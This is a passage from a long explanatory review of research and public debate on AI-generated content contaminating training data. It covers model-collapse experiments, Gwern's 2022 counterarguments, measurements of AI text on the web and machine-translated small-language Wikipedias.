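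The problem persisted as generators improved. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues used thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make images of 200 ImageNet categories, then trained classifiers only on each generator's images. When the prompts gave just the category name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though they followed prompts more accurately. Their pictures clustered in a narrow, attractive style. Detailed captions based on real photographs restored much of the variety, but fine textures remained unrealistic. Because the training data included no real photographs, the experiments don't measure how much harm a 20% share of generated pictures would do.

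Varied captions may also explain a reassuring result from Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*. They gradually replaced 2.8 million captioned web pictures with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the original captions. A model trained on the mixtures found the picture that matched a text about equally well, even when every training picture was generated. But its scores were low throughout, because it had less than a hundredth of the data used for the best-known model of this type, so they had less room to fall. Social biases grew on some measures and shrank on others. Chen and colleagues thought that blurred faces in the generated pictures might have kept the models from learning about gender or ethnicity.

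### Advice on watermarks and filters

Hataya and colleagues argued that people who publish image generators have a responsibility to prevent contamination, and recommended visible or invisible watermarks. They advised people who build datasets from the web to filter out generated images or at least mark them.

Watermarks work only if users leave them on. The official web services added them, but the researchers found other software that let users turn them off. The researchers themselves disabled Stable Diffusion's watermark when they made their two datasets.

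They also called for better detectors, after two simple ones had distinguished real from generated pictures only 83% and 86% of the time. If a detector were wrong about 15% of both kinds, and a fifth of a collection were generated, filtering would reduce the generated share to about 4% but would also throw away 15% of the real photographs. By the researchers' figures, leaving the generated pictures in would lower a classifier's accuracy by about one point, so the filter might not be worth using. Simard had reached much the same conclusion about translations. Marking images seems better than deleting them, because generated pictures helped the classifier when real ones were scarce but harmed the captioning model.

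### One generation and assumed shares

The experiments covered a single generation, in which other models were trained on images made by Stable Diffusion. The researchers did not train a further model on the small generator's output, so they could not tell whether recall would keep falling with each generation or level off.

They also chose the shares of 20%, 40% and 80% without estimating when, or whether, the web would reach them. They cited OpenAI's figure of 2 million DALL·E images a day but did not use it to make a forecast. By early November, OpenAI was reporting 4 million a day. If people had posted every one of them with a caption, DALL·E images would have taken about ten months to make up a fifth of a collection that also held 5 billion real pictures, and almost 14 years to make up four-fifths. The true times could have been much longer, because people posted only some of their pictures,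 or much shorter, because other generators were adding more and use was growing quickly. Based on this rough estimate, the 20% results, where the losses were small, were probably the most relevant to the next few years.

The researchers acknowledged that they had used only one generator and that their prompts might be simpler than what users type. They also did not simulate how people choose which pictures to post. That selection might remove flawed images, such as elephants with two trunks, but could reduce variety further.

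A revised version, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2023), appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision the following year. To address one of the weaknesses they had admitted, the researchers wrote a program that imitated the way people elaborate their requests, producing between 200 and 1,300 different prompts for each ImageNet category. They released the revision in August 2023, after the first papers on model collapse, so only the November 2022 experiments count as evidence of what researchers knew before 2023. All the results given here for Hataya and colleagues come from the November 2022 version.

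### The step to repeated generations

Martínez, Hernández and colleagues, working in Spain and Scotland, extended the experiment to several generations to see what would happen if each new generator was trained partly on the last one's output. Their March 2023 paper, *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, cited the earlier experiment as an initial study.

Hataya and colleagues trained a small generator on about a thousand photographs of flowers, added its pictures to the training set, and trained a new generator on the enlarged set, repeating this until they had a fourth generator. When each addition was as large as the existing set, the fourth generator could not produce a decent picture of a flower, although an eighth of its training pictures were still real. Quality fell more slowly when each addition was half the size of the existing set, which left about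 30% of the final training set real. Training for twice as long did not prevent the decline.

These generators failed even though the real photographs stayed in the training set. This is probably because a simple generator trained on so few examples makes systematic errors that do not cancel out as images accumulate. The result is therefore weak evidence about a large generator trained on billions of images, and the researchers called it preliminary.

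Martínez and colleagues wrote in their June paper that Hataya and colleagues' work had inspired them, and that they believed they were the first to study how such effects accumulate. Taori and Hashimoto had already studied repeated rounds, but not with whole generated pictures.

This time, each of nine generations learned only from the previous generator's pictures. With larger collections of flowers and birds, the generators ended up producing noise. With handwritten digits and strong guidance, a classifier still recognised nearly all the digits in every generation, but they came to look much the same. With weak guidance, the digits stayed varied, but some lost their shape.

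## The public argument over polluted training data in 2022

Outside the research literature, people argued about polluted training data on forums, on mailing lists and in the press. The argument picked up after OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and again when ChatGPT appeared in November. Few participants had run an experiment, but they asked two practical questions that researchers had mostly not addressed: whether developers needed new data from the web at all, and whether generated material can do harm if nobody can detect it.

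### How people stated the worry

A newcomer to LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, asked whether AI-generated material would dilute the training data for later models. The newcomer argued that if much of the internet came from old models, new models would learn to imitate them and progress would slow. Filtering would not help for long, because developers were trying to make output that nobody could tell from human work, and their filters would get worse as they succeeded. The newcomer added that this would happen only if AI advanced slowly enough for the internet to fill with generated material first.

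Other users replied that OpenAI had trained DALL·E 2 on about 650 million images, while Google Images held 136 billion. On those figures, OpenAI had used less than half a percent of what was available. The newcomer accepted the correction about images but still expected trouble with text, since few people would label machine-written text as such.

A similar comment appeared on LessWrong under a post by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The post summarised *Will we run out of ML data* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which projected when developers would run out of data. The paper came out on 10 November, so the comment is no older than that. The commenter thought generated text was a much worse problem than a shortage of data. They argued that bad text would teach models to write badly, and that even good text would reinforce the models' oddities, leaving them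 "permanently pegged to styles and topics of interest in 2010-2030".

The commenter cited Google Translate as evidence. Website owners had published its translations, programs looking for parallel text had collected them, and removing them had taken a lot of effort. When someone asked how Google had done it, the person who answered gave no details, being unsure whether Google had published the method, but said it had to be automatic because people could not have checked so many pages. Google had in fact described its watermark in 2011, and Rarrick and colleagues had published a filter for machine-translated text the same year. The precedent supports both sides of the argument, because contamination had happened much as the commenter feared, but Google Translate had kept working.

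The claim about 2010–2030 has dates in it, but it depends on a share of generated text that the commenter did not give. Suppose human style moves one step between rounds of training, and each model averages fresh human text with the previous model's output. The model then settles

1/(1 − λ)

steps behind current style, where λ is the generated share. That is one step with no generated text, two steps if half the text is generated, and ten if nine-tenths is. Models would be out of date, but they would keep moving as fast as people do. In this sketch they stay pegged to one period only if human text disappears altogether, although keeping all the old text in the training set would make them lag further.

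### Cook and Ippolito in the press

In December 2022, Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, described the feedback loop to a general audience. She warned that bigger and more convincing models would pick up and spread the falsehoods of earlier ones. She quoted Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, who had told her colleague Will Douglas Heaven that AI images had contaminated the internet forever. Cook expected pictures from 2022 to end up in "any model that is made from now on".

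Cook made a stronger claim than most people did, since he wrote off every later model and did not say "may". If his claim is taken literally, a single model trained only on older pictures would disprove it. He probably meant models trained on a fresh scrape of the web, and for those the claim is plausible, because nobody could find and remove every generated picture. But the claim is only about what the data will contain, and Cook does not say in the quotation how much harm he expected. A model could be trained on a few thousand generated images from 2022 among billions of others and be no worse for it.

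Daphne Ippolito, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, expected good data guaranteed to be free of AI output to become harder to find, according to Heikkilä. Developers could no longer collect text blindly if they wanted to keep biases and falsehoods from becoming deeply embedded in later models. Ippolito asked whether they needed the entire internet or could select the high-quality parts.

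Ippolito's prediction is conditional and includes a remedy. It concerns the effort and care needed to build better models, and she did not suggest that building them would become impossible. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, had tried in May to refute that stronger claim.

### Gwern's essay and its date

Gwern's reply first appeared as a comment on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022), a LessWrong post by the user Swimmer963. He later explained that he had seen the worry several times on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. A long Hacker News thread about Imagen, Google's new image generator, finally annoyed him enough to answer, because most people in it accepted that such models would pollute their own training data. He exempted Jack Clark, who had considered the idea repeatedly in his newsletter Import AI and used it in short stories,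 because Clark treated it more thoughtfully.

The essay is now titled *Model Collapse Won't Happen* (Gwern, 2022). Gwern dates it to 30 May 2022 and last modified it in May 2026. The title and a closing section's mention of Stable Diffusion must be later additions, since the term "model collapse" dates from 2023 and Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. The four numbered arguments are probably close to what he wrote in May 2022, because the opening of the comment matches the essay and the newest model those arguments mention is Facebook's OPT, which he describes as still being released. But one link goes to a paper from June 2022, so he has edited at least the links and may have changed some of the wording.

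### Slow spread and enough old data

His first argument was that the web never contained "natural" media. Phones process every photograph heavily, and people add filters, retouching and computer graphics before choosing what to post, yet models learned well from the results. He also thought generated material would spread slowly, because GPT-3 had been available for some time and people and older software still wrote most of the text online.

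Processed photographs are a weak comparison because a filter changes a picture of something that was in front of the camera, while a generator has to make up the scene as well. The point about slow spread was reasonable in May 2022 but did not hold for long. By 19 December, more than a million people had used ChatGPT, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to spot AI-generated text* (2022). Not all of them published what it wrote, but even slow spread would only have postponed the problem.

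The second argument, that enough data already exists, is much stronger. Gwern's critics often pointed out that image models needed hundreds of millions of pictures to learn what a person learns from far fewer. He agreed, but argued that if such inefficient methods could produce nearly photorealistic pictures from existing data, better methods would produce better pictures from the same data. A developer can always go back to the old collection, so pollution cannot force image quality below what that collection supports.

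He gave a similar answer to the objection that old collections lack variety. Critics often dismissed an impressive generated picture by finding something like it online and saying that the model had copied it. If the similar picture was in the training data, he argued, later models could learn from it too. If it wasn't, the model had generated its picture without training on the similar one, and later models could do the same.

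Developers had also left a great deal of material unused. Gwern's examples included

- more than 100 million images on Pixiv, a Japanese art site
- more than 400 million on DeviantArt, most of which he doubted that OpenAI had used
- art on Twitter, which blocked Common Crawl
- comics, illustrated books, films and television.

He put the total at billions of high-quality images, with hundreds of millions more each year. Some of his figures are very rough, though some large errors would not change the total much. For example, he estimated 13 million commissioned images from Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, by assuming that its buyers spent an average of $200 each, all of it on images at $50 apiece.

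Old data does go out of date, and generated content may contaminate the material added each year. A collection that ends in 2021, for example, has no pictures of a phone released in 2025 and no discussion of a later election. Text was also the harder case, since Villalobos and colleagues expected good text to run out decades before images. Gwern allowed that developers might have to do serious engineering or pay for data, and compared the shortage to the lack of filet mignon at $5 a pound. His view was close to that of Ippolito, who expected clean data to become harder to get, though he expected it to remain available at a price.

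### People choose what to post

Third, Gwern argues that a model can outperform the examples it learned from, because recognising a good picture is easier than making one. People generate many pictures and post the ones they like. Stricter selection gives the next model better examples.

People's choices about which pictures to post can have a strong effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a generator draws hands correctly 20% of the time, and people post every picture with good hands but only a quarter of the others. Half of the posted pictures then have good hands. If each new model reproduces the mix of pictures posted before it, and people keep choosing in the same way, the share with good hands rises to 80% and then to 94%. The people choosing provide a check from outside the loop, as Yarowsky's use of whole documents did in 1995.

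By the same arithmetic, selection also reduces variety. If people post glamorous portraits at twice the rate of other pictures, and portraits start at 10% of the model's output, they make up 47% after the same three rounds. Fresh human pictures would slow both the improvement and the loss of variety. Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, predicted something like that loss in BBC Science Focus' *AI art's hidden echo chamber is about to implode*, an undated article from after DALL·E 2's release. He expected models that learned from their own art to converge on whatever was popular and to stagnate. Selection probably does improve the average picture, as Gwern argued, but it may also be one reason unusual pictures disappear.

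Gwern thought bad pictures would help too. Someone who posts a picture of a mangled hand on Twitter with the tag #dall-e-fail has labelled it as a mistake, and a later model can learn from it what to avoid. This works only if the picture and its label reach the training set together. As Gwern had noted in his second argument, Twitter blocked Common Crawl, so a collection built from those crawls would have missed the tweet.

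### Mistakes as a style

In the fourth argument, Gwern divided errors into random and systematic ones, and wrote that random errors do little harm because neural networks tolerate them. A network can still mostly learn to classify ImageNet's photographs when 99% of the labels are scrambled, as long as the rest are correct.

This is less surprising given that ImageNet has 1,000 categories. If 99% of the elephant pictures get a random label, about 1.1% are still labelled as elephants and only about 0.1% as any other given category, so the correct label is about eleven times as common as any other. Training on such data takes more computing, as Gwern acknowledged. Bansal and colleagues' results for translation fit this, but they found the regular patterns in machine translations much harder to make up for, so the argument about polluted data has to depend more on systematic errors than on random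 ones.

DALL·E 2 was bad at drawing hands, and people feared that all later models would be too. Gwern replied that if an error is consistent enough for a critic to notice, a model can learn it as a style. A model trained on Salvador Dalí's paintings of melting watches can still draw an ordinary watch, because it has learned to associate the melting ones with Dalí. In the same way, a later model would learn to associate strange hands with DALL·E 2, perhaps with help from the watermark in the corner of DALL·E 2's pictures. Users could already ask for images in the style of DeepDream, an older program known for psychedelic dogs.

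The argument holds only if something in the request separates the two kinds of picture. Dalí's name can do this because it usually appears beside his paintings. But suppose a fifth of the pictures captioned "a pianist" came from DALL·E 2 and no caption mentions it. A model that learns this mix will answer a request for a pianist with DALL·E 2's hands about one time in five. It may well be able to recognise those hands, as Gwern said, but nothing in the request rules them out. A developer could solve this by running a detector over the collection and tagging the generated pictures, which is close to the marking that Hataya and colleagues recommended.

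Generated pictures can't be tagged if the detector misses them. Gwern answered that if nobody can see a style, the generator has succeeded and there is nothing to worry about. But his two kinds of error leave out the possibility that generated pictures are individually fine but too alike. Hataya and colleagues found evidence of this six months later. A critic looking at any one picture of an elephant in dry grass would find no mistake, and would not notice that pictures of elephants in rivers were missing.

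### Filter it or ignore it

A reader of Epoch's post similarly argued that developers could train a classifier to remove generated text that was bad and easy to recognise, and that any generated text they couldn't recognise must be good enough to keep.

The second half is true in an extreme case. If a model produced every kind of text exactly as often as people do, adding its output would change nothing on average. But a detector can fail long before that point. Suppose 1% of human forum posts are about beekeeping, and a model writes perfect posts on every other subject, in the usual proportions, but none on beekeeping. Given one post at a time from an equal mix of human and generated posts, the best possible detector would label the beekeeping posts human and everything else generated. It would be right about all the generated posts but only 1% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy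 of 50.5%, barely better than chance. Yet a new model trained only on the generated posts would have nothing about beekeeping in its training data.

The general formula for the best detector's accuracy on an equal mix is

½(1 + *D*),

where *D* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between how often people and the model produce any one kind of text. In the example *D* is 1%. If the best detector is right 55% of the time, *D* is 10%, and a subject that takes up a tenth of human writing could be missing. The formula also contains some good news for the author of the dilemma. If generated text makes up a share λ of the training data, no kind of text becomes rarer or more common by more than λ*D*. With *D* at 1% and a fifth of the data generated, that is 0.2 percentage points. Undetectable text therefore does little harm to common things, at least in one round, but 0.2 points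 is a lot for something that makes up only 1% of the data.

Real detectors are worse than the best possible one, which leaves another way for bad text to go undetected, as replies on LessWrong showed. One user had seen a project where the generated data was poor but impossible to distinguish from real data. A classifier with no more knowledge than the generator will tend to miss the generator's mistakes. For example, it can't catch a wrong date in a fluent sentence without information about the correct one. The user asked why anyone would generate such text if a classifier could detect the mistakes. Others answered that people who did not care would produce it in huge quantities.

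One user said that a developer might need a classifier as capable as the model it was about to train, and would not have one yet. The user thought it might be simpler to use only text from years ago or from trusted sources. The same user mentioned that writing assistants make human text look more like a machine's by correcting people's grammar.

One reader objected that models could still recognise each other's text because it was so predictable. Another replied that users should try turning up the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Someone else expected quality to keep rising as long as the supply of good data grew, even with some extra noise. The person who posed the dilemma added a note to the comment, calling it glib, saying that it glossed over some key details, and withdrawing support for it.

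### What detectors could do in December 2022

The first half of the dilemma, that developers can filter bad text, was also in doubt. Ippolito told MIT Technology Review that an easy sign of machine text was too many uses of "the", if there was enough text to count them. If "the" makes up 6% of human words and 7% of a model's, the expected difference in a 100-word post is one word, which is well within ordinary variation. In 10,000 words it is 100, about four times the usual variation. So a developer might be able to identify a website full of machine text but not a single short comment, and a model trained on a billion such comments would still learn to use "the" too often.

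Ippolito and her colleagues had also found in 2019 that people preferred the machine's clean text and tended to think a person had written it. Automatic detectors could identify the same text because it used too many common words. Text can therefore seem good to readers and still be easy for a program to detect, which is another case the dilemma leaves out.

Irene Solaiman, policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, had studied detection at OpenAI when it released GPT-2. She said that text from bigger models was harder to detect and that detectors could not keep up with ChatGPT, as OpenAI had expected in 2019. Most available detectors relied on GPT-2 or other old models. Stack Overflow's moderators were using detectors and rules of thumb to enforce their ban on ChatGPT's answers, but the magazine judged this almost impossible. The answers often looked right but were wrong, which made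 them a real example of poor text that was hard to detect.

OpenAI was working on a watermark. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending a year at the company, described it as a secret signal in the model's choice of words. Like Google's 2011 watermark, it would have missed other companies' output.

### The argument about culture

Some people worried more about what training on AI output would do to art and taste than about its effect on the next model. On 19 December 2022, Francis Hunger wrote on nettime, a mailing list about internet culture, that "AI feeds into AI". He called training collections snapshots of culture, and described the early ones as uncontaminated but expected the next ones to be contaminated. However, some early collections already contained machine output. LAION-5B included pictures from older image generators, and C4 included machine-translated patents.

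Holmes (2022), in *Spamming the Data Space*, agreed with Hunger but asked him what effects he foresaw. He pointed out that marketing had worked this way for decades. Companies advertise, ask people what they want, and get answers shaped by their own past advertising, which is another case of performative prediction. Nielsen had systematically measured American television audiences since the early 1950s, when it attached recording devices to thousands of sets. To Holmes, culture seemed to have degraded as a result, but also to have become more diverse and inclusive.

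In the closing section he added to his essay, Gwern has a different worry, that generators might be too good. A new style starts out rough and needs a small group of people to stay with it while it improves. If anyone can produce excellent pictures in any style at almost no cost, people may move on from each new thing before such a group can form. He was already seeing beautiful images from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion scroll past in the feed without anyone saving them. If he is right, fewer new human styles would become established enough to enter later training sets in any number, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

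## What happened to the web and to later models

In 2022 people argued about generated text without knowing how much of it there was. Several teams have since measured it, using web archives and software that recognises machine writing, and found that it increased rapidly. Others have trained chains of models on generated data and found that how much the models deteriorate depends heavily on what happens to the older, human data.

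### New websites from 2022 to 2025

The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of web pages, so researchers can use it to estimate when a site appeared. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled web addresses for each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with at most one from any site, and retrieved the Archive's first copy of each. They took the longest paragraph from each page and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English.

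Researchers ran text from websites through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that classifies writing as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. The share of sites with AI-assisted or AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to about 35% by mid-2025.

Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors before choosing Pangram. It made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 human and 20 machine-written texts in each range of lengths. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts would make no mistakes on 20 of them about 36% of the time. There is better evidence that Pangram does not often flag human writing, because it flagged almost nothing from the months before ChatGPT. However, it failed to detect text from two older OpenAI models, so it may have missed some machine writing from those months.

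The researchers then tested six feared effects of AI text. They asked roughly 300 American adults whether they believed in each one, and checked whether a matching measurement changed with the monthly share of AI text.

| Feared effect | Adults who tended to agree | Measurement | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | 60.9% | Similarity in meaning between pages | Yes |
| More false statements | 75.1% | Claims that human checkers refuted | No |
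| Artificially cheerful writing | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | Yes |
| Fewer links to sources | 69.9% | Outbound links per 1,000 words | No |
| Longer text that says less | 60.7% | How far a page's text can be compressed | No |
| One uniform style | 83.0% | Shared three-character sequences | No |

The finding most relevant to later models is that AI pages were, on average, 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human pages were. But the scores were 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages, on a scale where 1 means identical, so most AI pages still had little in common.

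The result on false statements is weak evidence that accuracy held up. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so they covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. They could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. The monthly comparisons also can't separate the effect of AI text from the effects of other changes to the web in those years.

### A tenth or a third of English pages

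A developer who scrapes the web collects old pages along with new ones, so the share of generated text in a crawl should be lower than 35%. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A free version of Pangram flagged 10% of the pages in the latest snapshot.

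It flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the same figure that Dolezal and colleagues had reached by another method. But according to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages give a date in their code, and these may not be typical.

The free detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably by mistake. When the researchers also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial version, the two versions agreed on 96%, largely because both classed most pages as human. A second statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, implies that both versions flagged only a little under half of the pages that either one flagged. The detector's overall total is more reliable than its verdict on any single page.

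Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a much larger sample, with 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They also corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The basic idea is simple. If a share *p* of pages contains AI text, a detector flags a share

*F* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *s* is the share of AI pages that it catches and *f* is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. Rearranging gives

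*p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For example, if a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, the true share of AI pages is about 23%. The researchers' full model makes this correction for many groups of pages at once and combines two detectors on English text.

They estimated *f* from snapshots made before 2022, treating every flag as a mistake. The free Pangram detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of pages in English alone and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They estimated *s* from collections of text of known origin. The detector caught about 72% of fully machine-written English but only 36% of machine-written text in other languages. Estimates for those languages are therefore much less certain, especially because the collections covered few of them and used machine-written text from models of about 2023.

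Visokay and colleagues estimated, after correction, that 24% of all pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a model had written or revised. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% among pages entirely in English and 17.0% among pages with no English.

The English figure is more than three times Pew's, although both teams sampled the same archive a month apart and used the same free detector. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for not correcting for the detector's errors, but correction explains only a small part of the gap. Applying the rates above for missed pages and Pew's own 1% false-alarm rate raises Pew's figure from 10% to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with very little text, which made up about 42% of the archive. If Pew's sample contained the same share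 of these pages and the detector flagged none of them, excluding them would raise the corrected figure to about 22%. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the score each team required to count a page.

The two studies agree much better about where AI text is found.

| Type of site | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
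| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses and personal pages. A developer who favours prominent sites will therefore collect less AI text but lose most of the web's small and unusual sites.

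All these percentages are shares of pages, so a page that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied counts as much as one that a chatbot wrote entirely. But some of the chatbots' habits have spread. Bestvater and colleagues found that the kind of dash that chatbots favour had become about twice as common since 2023 on pages published after ChatGPT's release, and that sentences built on the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. This suggests that Dolezal and colleagues' measure of style, which compares sequences of three characters, was too crude to detect some real changes.

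### Machine translation before the chatbots

Machine translation had been adding text to the web for much longer. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied sentences from 32 Common Crawl snapshots made between December 2017 and February 2020, so their results describe the web before ChatGPT. They merged an existing collection of translated sentence pairs into groups with the same meaning. If "hello" matched "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, all three went into one group.

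The result was 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Of these, 57.1% belonged to groups that covered at least three languages. That is a share of the sentences for which the researchers had a translation, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation.

Thompson and colleagues concluded from the poor quality of the translations in the large groups that machines had produced most of them. A program that rates translations gave an average of 74.5 to sentences that appeared in two languages and 68.3 to those in eight or more. This evidence is indirect. The result may also be exaggerated, because the software that matched sentences tends to select machine translations over human ones, and because Common Crawl follows links, including those from a page to its own translations.

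Another observation supports their conclusion. The makers of a separate collection of translated web text told them that, for small languages, simple rules for filtering out text from translation plug-ins removed most of the text they had gathered. In 2011, Google's researchers had traced about half of their Tagalog text to such plug-ins.

The problem was worst in languages with the least text. Groups covered an average of 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most data, and 8.6 for the ten with the least. Sentences translated into many languages also covered an unusual mix of subjects. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by subject and put 22.5% of those with one translation under conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those in at least eight languages. Many of the latter came from shallow articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners, apparently written in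 English to earn advertising money and then translated in bulk. A model trained on this material in a language with little text will learn a narrow range of subjects as well as bad grammar.

### Wikipedias with few editors

For some small languages, Wikipedia is the largest source of text online, so its quality matters more than its size suggests. *Ranljivi jeziki so obsojeni na počasno smrt*, the Slovene edition of Judah's article for MIT Technology Review, describes the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned the language, took it over. He believes only one or two Greenlanders had ever written for it. Many of the other contributors had pasted in machine translations they could not read, including an article that gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted nearly everything and started again.

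Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated to MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, contained machine-generated passages. These figures are informed guesses, and they may not hold for other editions because the languages weren't chosen at random.

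*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) made a more systematic check of 889 Wikipedia articles on selected subjects in many languages. It counted an article if somebody had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, or if an account that looked like a bot had created it or made most of its recent edits. These articles made up 13.3% of the total, with 41.5% in Swahili, 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European languages. This method misses text that editors pasted in from a chatbot, and it includes translations that editors carefully corrected.

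Such corrections may be common in some editions. *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on Diff, a blog for Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that editors in Indian languages have used the tool to create 59,641 articles, and that other editors delete these less often than articles written from scratch. But a low deletion rate is reassuring only if somebody is checking the articles. The Gujarati edition had 84 active editors and three administrators for about 30,800 articles in May 2026. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more than six million articles, nearly all written by a single bot that was running long before chatbots existed.

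Detectors cannot always separate these cases. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), one detector flagged 57 Italian articles by the same contributor as AI-generated, and another flagged none of them. According to the contributor's notes, the articles were translations from the French Wikipedia.

Judah describes a vicious circle in which translation software learns from bad pages and then helps people write more of them. The mechanism is plausible, and it matches what Google's researchers feared in 2011. But translation software for a language with 57,000 speakers would probably be poor anyway, because there is so little text to learn from.

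### Nine generations of a small language model

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Shumailov and colleagues. They took OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had trained on a large collection of text, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then repeated the following steps for nine generations.

1. Cut the training text into passages of 64 tokens.
2. Have the current model write the next 64 tokens after each passage.
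3. Collect what it wrote into a new dataset of the same size.
4. Train the next model on that dataset.

The researchers measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text (higher is worse). OPT-125m scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations were trained only on generated text, their scores were 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time, the scores worsened only slightly.

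More and more of the model's writing became highly predictable, which fits the loss of rare cases, but it also included strange passages that the first model would almost never have written. Given an opening about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition was not the whole explanation, since a penalty on repeated phrases roughly doubled the perplexity.

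This is convincing evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence about the web, because the model was tiny, it generated text by beam search, and in the worst case every original article disappeared after the first round. Even then, the later models predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m did before seeing any of it.

Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar decline in images. In one test, they trained a generator on photographs of faces and kept adding its pictures to the training set. Its FID score, where lower is better, had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues interpreted this curve as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that collapse had been avoided.

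### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the definitions of model collapse into three families. Some concern a model's average error on real data, others concern changes in the range of its output, such as losing rare cases or producing invented ones, and one concerns how much a model improves with more data. A model can collapse under one definition but not another. Their review is useful but not neutral, because Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

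The most alarming result they discuss is from Dohmatob and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that even a small share of generated data causes "a critical degradation" unless that share shrinks towards zero. A simple calculation shows how this and the finding that error stays limited when generated data accumulates alongside human data can both be true, although they seem to conflict.

Suppose a model has to learn an average from *n* examples. Individual examples vary with a standard deviation of 1, a share λ of them is generated, and the average of the generated examples is wrong by an amount *b*. The expected squared error is then roughly

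1/*n* + (λ*b*)².

If *b* is 1 and λ is 1%, then with 1,000 examples the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0001, so the generated data hardly matters. With a million examples, the first term falls to 0.000001, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the generated data. Collecting more of the same mixture no longer helps, but the total error does not grow, and it is lower than it was with 1,000 examples.

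A tiny share of generated data can therefore limit what a developer gains from a very large dataset without ruining the model. Whether this limit is critical depends on how wrong the generated data is, not just on its share of the dataset. Bansal and colleagues found a similar result for back-translated text.

Averages can also differ from what happens to a particular model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single chain of models, since no developer can afford to train thousands of chains and average them. With the refitted bell curve, for example, the average squared error over many chains can grow without limit because a few drift very far, while almost every chain narrows to a point. A developer would care more about that loss of variety than about the average error.

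Schaeffer and colleagues expected models to lose some rare cases even if human data stays in the pool, but could not say how many or how quickly. Researchers had also tested training on a fixed-size sample from a growing pool. Error appeared to stabilise, though nobody had yet proved that it must. Almost all the work on accumulation had measured average error, so it provided little evidence that models would keep rare cases.

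### Training practice and later models

Schaeffer and colleagues based their optimism partly on how developers were working in early 2025. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. Developers were getting better at filtering new data, and the leading ones already had copies of the web from before ChatGPT. Developers also normally trained each new model from scratch, unlike in some experiments, where each model started from the previous one's parameters.

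These conditions are much milder than replacement. But Schaeffer and colleagues gave no figure for how much generated text any leading developer was training on. The human share of the available text was also falling.

Developers add some generated text to training sets on purpose. After a model has learned to predict text from the web, they train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Dolezal and colleagues expect web contamination to matter little at this stage, because most of the data is newly generated or comes from environments in which models attempt tasks. Developers can select among these examples, so success with them doesn't show that unlabelled text from the web is harmless.

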